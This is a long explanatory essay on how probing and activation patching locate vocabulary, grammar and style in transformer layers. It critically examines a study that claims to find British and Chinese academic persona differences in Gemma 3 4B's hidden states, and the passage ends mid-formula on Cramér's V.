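# Where word choice, grammar and style appear in the layers of language models, and what this means for cultural differences

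## Layers, words, grammar and style: the background

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which the text passes through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. Researchers can record the numbers inside the model after each layer and test how well they can identify the text's subject, grammar and style from them. A property may be easier to detect in some layers than in others, and people have drawn conclusions from such differences about how to change a model's behaviour.

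Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, studied British and Chinese academic personas in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They argued that changing vocabulary alone would not address the deeper differences between the personas. Whether their results support this depends on what a layer does and how separable vocabulary, grammar and style are.

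### From tokens to next-word probabilities

A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3 has 262,144 of them, according to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that stays fixed after training. In the 4B version each list has 2,560 numbers, so the whole table has about 671 million entries, close to the 675 million embedding parameters listed in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

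The embedding depends only on the token, so "communication" has the same embedding in a sentence about diplomacy as in one about radio antennas. The layers add context. Each layer has two blocks, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The attention block works across tokens. For a given position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, multiplies the list at each of those positions by a learned matrix, and takes the weighted sum. Several of these operations, called attention heads, run in parallel with different matrices. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the list by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

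Neither block replaces the list it works on. Each adds its output to what was already there. Let $h_i^l$ be the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, meaning the list of numbers that the model holds for that token at that point, and let $h_i^0$ be the embedding. Then

$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^l = m_i^l + \text{FFN}^l(m_i^l).$$

Writing $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ for the outputs of the two blocks and substituting from the bottom up gives

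$$h_i^L = h_i^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_i^l + f_i^l).$$

Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so the last hidden state of a token is a sum of 69 lists: the embedding and 68 additions, two from each layer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some components do this. This complicates any claim about *where* a model keeps something, because information present at a late layer may come from an early one.

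To get a prediction, the model takes the last hidden state of the last token, rescales it (layer normalization, LN) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, so that they become probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the step in one line:

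$$p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1,\dots,t_n) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_n^L)).$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the stack again on the longer text to get the next token. The vocabulary is used at both ends of the stack, as embeddings at the bottom and as scores at the top.

Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Such a model can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Any prediction that depends on more than the current token requires attention.

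The plain running sum is still standard (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026, *Depth Memory*), but some recent large models no longer use it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer. Another design, attention residuals, gives each layer a combination of the earlier outputs with learned weights. Gemma 3 keeps the sum but rescales each block's output before adding it.

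Layer numbers are hard to compare across papers and models. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, recorded 35 hidden states per token in Gemma 3 4B, one for the embedding (layer 0) and one for each of the 34 layers. Jackson and colleagues presumably count the embedding too when they give the model 35 layers. The models listed in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) have from 16 to 80 layers, so layer 18 does not exist in the smallest and is in the bottom quarter of the largest. Comparisons between models therefore use relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. Layer 17 of 34, for example, has a relative depth of 0.5.

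Researchers often say that a property "emerges" at some layer. Here, the word refers to depth within a single pass through a finished model, not to progress in training. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures both, with recordings from the model OLMo 3 7B at 64 points up the stack at each of three moments in training, from random initialisation to step 1,413,814. A property could emerge low in the stack but near the end of training, or the reverse. "Early" and "late" also refer to layers, not to the beginning and end of a text.

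### Reading a hidden state with a probe

Researchers usually study what a hidden state reveals with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model itself stays unchanged. They run labelled texts through the model, save the hidden states after one layer, and fit the classifier to predict the label from those states. A common choice is logistic regression, $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, which gives each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the total into a probability. The score on new texts measures how readable the label is at that layer, and training a separate probe for each layer gives a curve over depth. Lee did this with 85 short statements, some coherent and the others contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise puzzling. Accuracy was 0.50, or chance, on the embeddings (layer 0) and peaked at 0.79 at layer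 18. It had to start at chance because Lee used the state of the prompt's last token, which is always the same in the fixed template, so all information about the statement had to arrive by attention. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points to the main limit of the method. The probe is trained separately from the model, so a high score shows that information is readable but not whether the model uses it, that is, whether changing the information would change the output.

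### One phrase, two structures

Take two noun phrases of the kind that fill academic prose about education:

- students' intercultural communication skill development
- the development of students' skills in communication between cultures

The two phrases mean much the same and share most of their content words, though one uses "between cultures" where the other uses "intercultural". They also share a lexical domain, which is the subject field or register of their words. Jackson and colleagues sorted vocabulary into six such domains: technical, theoretical, sociocultural, pedagogical, research methods and general. Both phrases would presumably count as a mixture of pedagogical and sociocultural.

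The two phrases differ in syntactic structure, the way the words combine. "Development" is the head of both, the noun that everything else describes. In the first phrase, four describing words come before the head (premodification), with no prepositions to show how they relate. In the second, the description follows the head (postmodification) in a chain of prepositional phrases. Landwehr (2025), in *The Interplay of Noun Phrase Complexity and Modification Type in Scientific Writing*, studied this choice in the Royal Society Corpus, a collection of English scientific writing from different periods. Premodification became more likely over time. It was also more common in subjects than in other positions, and in indefinite noun phrases than in definite ones. A preference for one form can therefore have causes unrelated to the writer's nationality.

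Now keep the two structures and change the content words:

| | Description before the head | Description after the head |
|---|---|---|
| Education | students' intercultural communication skill development | the development of students' skills in communication between cultures |
| Hospital care | patients' interhospital transfer delay reduction | the reduction of patients' delays in transfer between hospitals |

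Each phrase in the lower row has the same sequence of grammatical slots as the one above it but shares no content words with it. A probe for lexical domain should distinguish the rows regardless of column, and a probe for structure should distinguish the columns regardless of row. Lee cites the extreme case of such a swap, Chomsky's "colorless green ideas", which keeps its grammatical form although the words no longer make ordinary sense together.

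The columns also differ in their words. The right-hand phrases contain "the", "of", "in" and "between", and have nine words where the left-hand phrases have five. A program could therefore sort the columns perfectly by counting words, with no information about grammar. To rule that out, a test needs phrases that arrange identical words differently, such as "students' communication skill development" and "students' skill development communication", the second of which names a kind of communication. Word order also affects a transformer's hidden states, because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the left-hand education phrase, the state for "development" can carry information from all four modifiers, while in the right-hand phrase only "the" precedes it.

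Style consists of recurring choices among ways of saying the same thing. A writer who packs descriptions in front of the noun in text after text, whatever the subject, has a style, though one compact noun phrase isn't enough to make one. Some stylistic choices are structural, like this one, and others are choices of words, such as using "cross-cultural" instead of "intercultural" or adding "perhaps" to soften a claim. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, counts vocabulary, formality and preferences among synonyms as style, along with sentence length and the use of active or passive voice.

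This overlap makes it hard to measure style separately. *IDIOLEX* (2026), which deals with individual and dialectal variation, aims for representations that place texts in a similar style on different topics fairly close together, and texts with similar content in different styles further apart. In the table, two phrases in the same column should therefore be closer together than two in the same row. The paper also acknowledges that the signals of style and meaning are intertwined, which corpus linguistics helps explain. A register is the variety of language that goes with a situation, and *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) adopts Biber and Conrad's view that a register's features occur because they suit that situation. The typical words and noun phrases of academic writing about education, for example, tend to occur together, so real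 texts seldom fill all four cells of the table evenly.

### The argument about interventions

In their discussion, Jackson and colleagues conclude that the model separates the two nationalities first by "lexical selection" and only later by patterns of syntax and style, which they regard as more abstract. They add that vocabulary-level interventions, on their own, would fail to address this deeper, structural encoding. Such interventions change only which words enter or leave the model, by substituting words in the text, applying a list of banned or preferred words, or altering the probabilities of particular tokens.

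The step from the first claim to the second is short on the page. Written out, it needs four premises.

1. Signals of lexical domain peak in early layers.
2. Signals of syntax and style peak in later layers.
3. The layer at which a signal peaks is where the model represents the difference.
4. Vocabulary-level interventions reach only what peaks early.

*Conclusion:* such interventions, alone, leave the deeper cultural differences in place.

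Premises 1 and 2 are claims about measurements, and they have a well-known precedent. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported an ordering of linguistic information by depth in an older transformer. The architecture also lends the premises some support, because a word's embedding fully identifies the word, while information about how words are arranged can enter only through attention. But this bears only on where a signal can first appear. A signal present from layer 0 can persist or grow stronger through later layers, so it could peak almost anywhere. The phrase "lexical selection" can also mislead, because the model computes the probabilities for its next word after the last layer. A vocabulary signal in an early layer is most naturally read as information about words already in the text.

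Premise 3 turns a fact about a probe's score, or some other measure, into a fact about the model. In a running sum, a difference can remain present over many layers even if the measure peaks at only one of them.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, which yields the conclusion when combined with premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 only explains why changes of vocabulary would reach lexical differences at all. As a claim about text, premise 4 is plausible for content words. Replacing "intercultural" with "cross-cultural" leaves the compact education phrase just as compact, and swapping one adjective for another never moves a description to the other side of its noun. But that is true of English whatever happens in any layer, and it doesn't extend to function words. If the word "of" is banned from the output, the model can't write "the development of students' skills" and has to build the phrase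 some other way. On the input side, a different word has a different embedding, and every layer above then computes from the altered sum. "Deeper" can mean further up the stack or more abstract in the linguist's sense, and premise 4 is much easier to accept if the reader confuses the two meanings.

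## What it means for a signal to peak at a layer

A peak is just the highest point on a curve, so it depends on what researchers plot and how they summarise it. This affects the argument, because its first two premises compare the layers where signals peak and its third treats a peak as a location.

### Accuracy and selectivity

The simplest thing to plot is accuracy, the share of test items that the probe labels correctly at each layer. But a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks. For word classes such as noun and verb, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and remembering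 its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{Sel}_\ell = \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_\ell^{\text{control}}.$$

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of attention. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, with its own hidden layer, reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

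Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one scores highest. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6%, while its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that it helps the probe predict both real and random tags. But when they probed for grammatical links between words with a comparably simple probe, the first layer scored higher on both measures.

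This kind of control can understate vocabulary signals. The random tag depends on the word's identity, which hidden states do carry, so a high control score may reflect the model as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. A probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the paper, although another test suggested the opposite. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and found high accuracy in early layers with selectivity near zero. They attribute the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But the base form depends almost entirely on the written word, so a probe that recognises words will do well on both the real and the random labels.

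Nationality is a property of whole texts, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build control tasks for labels that apply to more than single words. One option is to shuffle the real labels. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) did this with measured properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people find them. They scored probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe predicts. It is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Selectivity is $R^2_{\text{obs}} - R^2_{\text{rand}}$, the score on the real values minus the score on the shuffled ones. The shuffled scores ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so the subtraction raised every real score, some far more than others. In encoder models, which read a text in both directions, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by raw $R^2$ but only 7.41%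 by selectivity.

How researchers shuffle the labels also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from different positions in a model's written-out reasoning, and one of its controls shuffles labels only among states from the same position. Selectivity then shows whether the probe can tell apart states that share a position. A study of nationality could likewise shuffle the British and Chinese labels only among texts on the same topic.

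### Peak layer and centre of mass

Once every layer has a score $S_\ell$, researchers usually reduce the curve to one number. The peak layer is the layer with the highest score. Tikhomirova and Wulff also compute a centre of mass, an average of relative depth in which each layer's weight is its gain over the worst layer:

$$\text{COM} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,(S_\ell - S_{\min})}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} (S_\ell - S_{\min})}.$$

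In a hypothetical model with five equally spaced layers and two probes, A and B, each probe's control score is the same at every layer, so its accuracy and selectivity curves have the same shape.

| Layer (relative depth) | 1 (0.2) | 2 (0.4) | 3 (0.6) | 4 (0.8) | 5 (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A's gain over its worst layer | 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
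| Probe B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| B's gain over its worst layer | 0 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |

$$\text{COM}_A = \frac{0.4(0.12) + 0.6(0.11) + 0.8(0.11) + 1.0(0.11)}{0.45} = \frac{0.312}{0.45} \approx 0.69$$

$$\text{COM}_B = \frac{0.4(0.15) + 0.6(0.18) + 0.8(0.02)}{0.35} = \frac{0.184}{0.35} \approx 0.53$$

A peaks at layer 2 and B at layer 3, but B has the earlier centre of mass. If A measured vocabulary and B measured syntax, an analyst using peak layer could report that vocabulary precedes syntax, while one using centre of mass could report the opposite from the same ten numbers.

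The two measures give different results because A rises early and then stays high. The later layers pull A's centre of mass deeper, although A was fully readable by layer 2. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) points out that centre measures match peaks only when the distribution over layers is roughly normal, which is true of B but not of A. Because the residual stream is a running sum, plateaus like A's should be common.

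Other summaries give other orderings. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports, among other measures, the first layer at which accuracy reaches 0.6, and by that rule A and B tie at layer 1. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, look for the layer with the largest gain in accuracy over the previous layer, $\text{Acc}_\ell - \text{Acc}_{\ell-1}$. In seven versions of BERT, an encoder model, each trained on a different language, they compared words used in their most frequent word class with words used in a less frequent one, such as "run" as a noun. The frequent uses came first by peak accuracy, at layer 3.6 on average against 6.1, but second by largest gain, at 2.3 against 1.3. The peak layer also differed between models, with accuracy on the frequent uses peaking at layer 2 in the Turkish model and layer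 6 in the German one.

### Other choices that move a peak

A's peak depends on a difference of 0.01. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.009, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by reporting the range of layers within one standard deviation of the best. For one of its five targets, the range covers nearly the whole network, so the paper does not treat that peak as a claim about depth. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probes a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy stays between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, so reporting a single peak layer would be misleading.

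Researchers must also choose whether to read the hidden state of one token or average over many, as *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, explains. At layer 0, before any attention, the average of a text's embeddings contains much information about its vocabulary, while the last token of a fixed template, which Lee used, contains none. A topic label could therefore peak in an early layer with averaging and in a middle layer with the last token. Tikhomirova and Wulff likewise found that the peaks for word properties depended on how they extracted the hidden states.

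The number of classes affects the height of a curve because chance is 0.50 for two equally common labels and 0.17 for six, the number of lexical domains that Jackson and colleagues used. Subtracting chance from every layer doesn't move the peak, but a label's difficulty can move it. Scores for an easy label reach their ceiling early, and noise then determines which layer is highest, while scores for a hard label have room to improve in later layers. Li and Subramani acknowledge that difficulty could explain part of the gap between base forms and grammatical endings, because there are far more base forms to choose from. A single task can also combine several curves. De Vries and colleagues found that in Dutch models, scores for verbs kept improving for more layers than scores for nouns, while scores for adjectives and adverbs declined in later layers.

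Probing only some layers can hide a peak. With only layers 1, 3 and 5, A would score highest at both 3 and 5, and would no longer peak before B.

Leaving out the embeddings (layer 0) removes the baseline. Suppose both invented probes scored 0.50 there. Their lowest score would then be 0.50, their centres of mass would move from 0.69 and 0.53 to 0.62 and 0.57, and A's largest gain would move from layer 2 to layer 1. If A instead scored 0.92 on the embeddings, its peak at layer 2 would not show what the layers contribute. A simple word count can serve as a similar baseline. In one of its tests, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* requires a probe on hidden states to score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only weighted word counts.

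### Readable information and used information

If all the measures agree and a signal clearly peaks at one layer, then by premise 3 the model represents the difference there. But as Belinkov objects, the model may still not use what the probe reads.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses and 50% by chance. In a further comparison, they replaced the pretrained word embeddings with random ones, and accuracy for that kind of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which shows that much of the tense information had come from the pretrained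 embeddings.

These were small models from before transformers became widespread, and they had one narrow task. A language model has to predict every next word, and tense, topic and nationality all help it do that. More properties are useful to it than to the earlier models, so the result only partly applies to language models.

Probes can still be informative. Each block of a transformer multiplies its input by learned matrices, so the next layer could also pick out information that a linear probe can recover. If a probe is selective and predicts a label better than both the embeddings and a word count do, the layers have made the label easier to read. Belinkov accepts such relative claims about how extractable a property is. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that a probe relies on with the features that most affect a model's true-or-false answers. The two sets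 overlapped only weakly, but removing the shared features flipped the answers substantially more than removing the same number of probe-only or random features, so the probe had found some of what the model used, along with much that it didn't.

This defence supports the claim that the model carries a difference, but not the claim that the peak is where the difference matters. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that what probes can read may differ from what affects the answer, using image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the objects affected the model's answer even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count well from those states, but changing them had no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example closer to syntax.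 Probes could read three facts about the nesting of brackets, including its depth, but the models used only one of them, which bracket was still waiting to be closed.

### Removing information and patching it in

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the information. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from the hidden states, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe scored more than one point higher than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered states. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

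Removing coarse word classes from BERT's last layer cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 89.7%, so the model evidently used that information. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85.1% accuracy against 59.3% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before and 94.2% after). Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a relationship. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because erasing them removed 738 of the 768 directions in a hidden state, and removing that many random directions also cut accuracy to 12.3%.

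Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal at each layer, which tests premise 3 directly. When BERT's input included the word it had to predict, removing word-class information harmed its predictions most at layer 11 of 12, with a loss of 41 points, although probes recovered word classes with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When the word was hidden, the removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes recovered word classes accurately only towards the last layers. The first result also conflicts with the ordering that Tenney and colleagues proposed, which places word classes in the early layers.

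Removing a signal can also mislead, because the method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the signal from what remains. When the signal was removed at any of the first seven layers and the word was visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A small effect from an early removal may therefore mean only that later layers rebuilt the signal.

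Activation patching puts information in instead of taking it out. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a source text and save its hidden states.
2. Run the model on a target text that differs, ideally, only in the property of interest.
3. At one layer, replace a hidden state in the target run with the one from the source run, or add the difference between them.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and measure how far the output has moved towards that of the source.

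If $p$ is the output of interest, such as the probability of a particular word, the effect of a patch at layer $\ell$ is

$$E(\ell) = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose a model gives the spelling "colour" a probability of 0.80 for a British writer and 0.20 for an American one. If a patch from the British run raises the American probability to 0.35, it closes 0.15 of the 0.60 gap, which is an effect of 0.25. An effect of 0 would mean the patch changed nothing, and 1 would mean it closed the whole gap.

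Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, compared patching with probing on every fourth layer of an 80-layer model. They tested for the expertise of the model's conversation partner, graded on four levels. Probe accuracy peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 and fell to near chance by layer 40. Patching had an effect of 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. On this evidence, intervening at the layer where probe accuracy peaks would barely change the model's behaviour.

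But part of that rise comes from the method itself. A patch at the last layer makes the patched state identical to the source's, so the effect there has to be 1. An early patch passes through many more layers, and if it changes only one position, attention in those layers can bring the old information back from other positions. Okamoto and Sarti also used a last-layer probe's confidence as their $p$, although probes could barely detect expertise at those depths. Two other checks support the general pattern. The overall difference between patched and unpatched final states rose with depth in a similar way, and late patches changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. The study covers one model and 28 synthetic conversations.

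Sometimes a probe can read a signal at the same layer where the model uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a direction in the model Chameleon-7B along which a probe separated two tasks perfectly at layer 5. Pushing the hidden states along that direction also had its largest effect at layer 5. But the probe results alone could not have singled out that layer, because they indicated a wide region from layer 0 to layer 15.

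A failed intervention is weak evidence that a model does not use a property. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered models of six sizes at eight stages of training by adding the direction a probe used for reading to their hidden states. The probes were nearly perfect throughout, yet steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage. Xun calls this the weakest kind of steering, since it changes one direction at one layer and the information may be spread more widely. Successful interventions also need care. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that the result can depend on the metric and on how researchers corrupt the input. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into abnormal states.

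The choice of which output to measure can matter most. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which researchers swapped whole hidden states at layer 20 while a model was reasoning towards an answer. The swap often changed which answer the model mentioned next, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no swap. Similarly, a patch between a British and a Chinese persona could change the next word without changing the essay's style.

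## British and Chinese academic personas in Gemma 3 4B

Jackson and colleagues had Gemma 3 4B play British and Chinese academics and write introductions to research articles. They trained probes to tell the two nationalities apart, picked out the positions where the probes gave the most extreme scores, and compared the grammar, stance and vocabulary there. When they compared whole sentences instead, the differences almost disappeared.

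### Six personas and 270 texts

The six personas combine two nationalities, British and Chinese, with three positions: student, postdoctoral researcher in English-medium instruction, and postdoctoral researcher in Chinese-medium instruction. Combining each persona with each of 45 prompt templates produced 270 texts, 135 per nationality. The "base" and "alt" templates are for texts of about 200 words on academic English, language teaching and academic practice in engineering education. The "theory" templates are for texts of about 300 words on engineering's links with ethics, social theory and political economy. The model always chose the most probable next token and could write at most 300 tokens. The longest text has 261 words, so the limit presumably cut off many of the "theory" texts.

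Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that some pairings of persona and topic are more plausible than others, but argue that their balanced design affects both nationalities equally. This is doubtful for the medium of instruction, because a British postdoc in Chinese-medium teaching is much rarer than a Chinese postdoc in English-medium teaching.

They saved the hidden states of the generated tokens, but not of the prompt, at what they call 35 layers. The model has 34, but the software setting they used also returns the embedding output, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does in the software, layer 18 is the output of the eighteenth layer, at a relative depth of 18/34, or 0.53.

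### The probe and its controls

For each text, Jackson and colleagues averaged the hidden states of all generated tokens at each layer into a single list, the text's centroid. They then trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to predict nationality from the centroids. They chose the best layer by cross-validation on 216 texts, testing each group of texts with a probe trained on the others. Accuracy was highest at layer 18, at 0.968, and the probe then labelled all 54 remaining texts correctly. Accuracy for role (student or postdoc) and medium of instruction also peaked at layer 18, at 0.940 and 0.884. The published tables give accuracy only for the best layer, so they don't show whether layer 18 is a sharp peak or part of a plateau.

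With shuffled nationality labels, the average accuracy at layer 18 was 0.499, so selectivity was 0.469. A second control trained the probe on one family of templates and tested it on another. Accuracy was above 0.844 in five of the six combinations, but dropped to 0.589 when the probe was trained on the base templates and tested on the theory templates. The probe therefore isn't just recognising particular topics.

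The third control was a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs from the finished texts. It scored 0.371 in cross-validation, far below the hidden-state probe. Jackson and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the hidden states contain more than lexical cues.

However, 0.371 is well below the roughly 0.50 expected from a classifier that finds nothing, so this one had probably learned a pattern that produced wrong predictions. The templates are the likely cause. Each template produced six texts on the same topic, three British and three Chinese, probably with much the same vocabulary. If a British text is in the test fold and the other five are in the training data, three of those five are Chinese and two are British. A classifier that copied the label of a randomly chosen text from the five would be right 40% of the time, and one that took a majority vote among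 them would always be wrong. The study used stratified folds, which balance the labels, but describes no rule that kept texts from the same template together.

Neuroimaging researchers know this problem. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) shows that a variable balanced across a whole dataset can produce systematic below-chance accuracy if the analysis ignores it when splitting the data. It also lists other causes of below-chance accuracy, including datasets on which many classifiers score below chance however the data are split, so the template explanation is likely but not certain. The text classifier got 25 of the 54 held-out texts right (0.463), which is compatible with either chance or the same bias.

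Either way, the score can't show that the words lack information about nationality. A fair test would keep all six texts from a template in the same fold, or train the text classifier on one family and test it on another, as Jackson and colleagues did with the hidden-state probe. But the hidden-state probe was trained on the same misleading texts and still reached 0.968. Sharing templates between folds would have lowered its score, if anything, so the nationality signal is strong.

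### A label in the prompt

A strong signal could simply reflect the persona's nationality, which the prompt gives and attention can copy into the hidden state of every token that follows. Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* lists 29 layers that can attend to a window of 1,024 tokens and five that can attend to the whole text. The outputs have at most 300 tokens, so unless the prompts were very long, every layer could attend to the nationality label from every generated token.

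Averaging would make such a copy easy to detect. The parts of a hidden state that reflect particular words vary from token to token and partly cancel out in the centroid, while a small component that is constant throughout the text remains. A probe could then reach 0.968 by detecting that the prompt specified a British academic, even if the model encoded nothing about how British academics write.

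None of the three controls rules this out. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to both the prompt and the writing. The tests across template families change the topic but keep the same persona clauses. The text classifier doesn't use the hidden states.

One way to separate the two explanations is to run each finished text through the model again without its prompt, since any remaining nationality signal would have to come from the text itself. Another is to give the prompts an arbitrary difference, such as an odd or even candidate number, and test whether a probe detects it as well as it detects nationality. The layer-0 centroid would also help, because it contains nothing copied from the prompt.

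A label that persists through 200 words of writing is still an encoding of nationality, and Jackson and colleagues claim only that this information is recoverable. But their conclusion is about *rhetorical* differences, and for those they rely on the next stage of the study.

### Contrasts at the highest-scoring positions

They trained a second probe on individual tokens, which gives each token a score. The sign indicates British or Chinese, and the size indicates how strongly. At layers 2, 10, 18, 24, 30 and 33, they selected the positions with the largest scores in either direction. One dataset contains windows of five consecutive tokens whose average score, ignoring sign, exceeded a threshold. The other contains single tokens that passed a separate threshold and weren't at the centre of a selected window. They set the thresholds at layer 24 to select the top 5% of windows and the top 2.5%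 of tokens, then used the same values at the other layers.

Stanza, a program that labels word classes and grammatical relations, then annotated the selected positions. An audit found nine recurrent kinds of error, and after corrections and the removal of doubtful cases, 6,961 windows and 2,353 single tokens remained. Besides grammar, the annotation covered hedges, which soften a claim ("may"), boosters, which strengthen it ("clearly"), modal verbs and the passive voice. The main differences were these:

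| Feature | Dataset | British | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier before its head | windows | 54.8% | 61.6% |
| Modifier after its head | windows | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Hedge | windows | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Booster | windows | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Passive | windows | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Noun as predicate | single tokens | 18.9% | 24.1% |
| Adverbial position | single tokens | 18.7% | 14.2% |

Jackson and colleagues had predicted five of these differences: the two kinds of modification, noun predicates, adverbial positions and hedges. Each appeared in only one of the two datasets. Jackson and colleagues suggest that windows capture contexts rich in modifiers, while single tokens more often capture predicates and positions in the clause. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

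The British positions leaned towards words about evaluation and process, such as "considerable", "supervisory" and "uncertainty", and the Chinese positions towards sociocultural words and words about internationalisation, such as "international" and "globalization". The difference was clear in the windows (odds ratio 1.89) but not significant in the smaller set of single tokens (1.43, p = 0.143). If the researchers tested the distinctive words on the same tokens they chose them from, they would have found some difference anyway.

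Spelling may also help a probe distinguish the personas. One of the six published examples of British words is "recognised", with an *s*, while the Chinese examples include "globalization" and "specialized", with a *z*. Three words are too few to establish a pattern, and some British publishers also use *z*. But if the model wrote "recognised" for British personas and "recognized" for Chinese ones, a probe could tell them apart by spelling alone, even if their rhetoric were the same.

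### Cramér's V and the order of the layers

To compare these differences across layers, Jackson and colleagues use two related statistics. Chi-square ($\chi^2$) compares a table of counts with the counts expected if nationality made no difference. For each cell, it takes the difference between the observed and expected counts, squares it and divides by the expected count, and then adds up the results. It grows with the number of observations, which varies between layers, from 1,048 windows at layer 33 to 1,411 at layer 10. Cramér's V corrects for this:

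$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \cdot \min(r-1,\,c-1)}}$$

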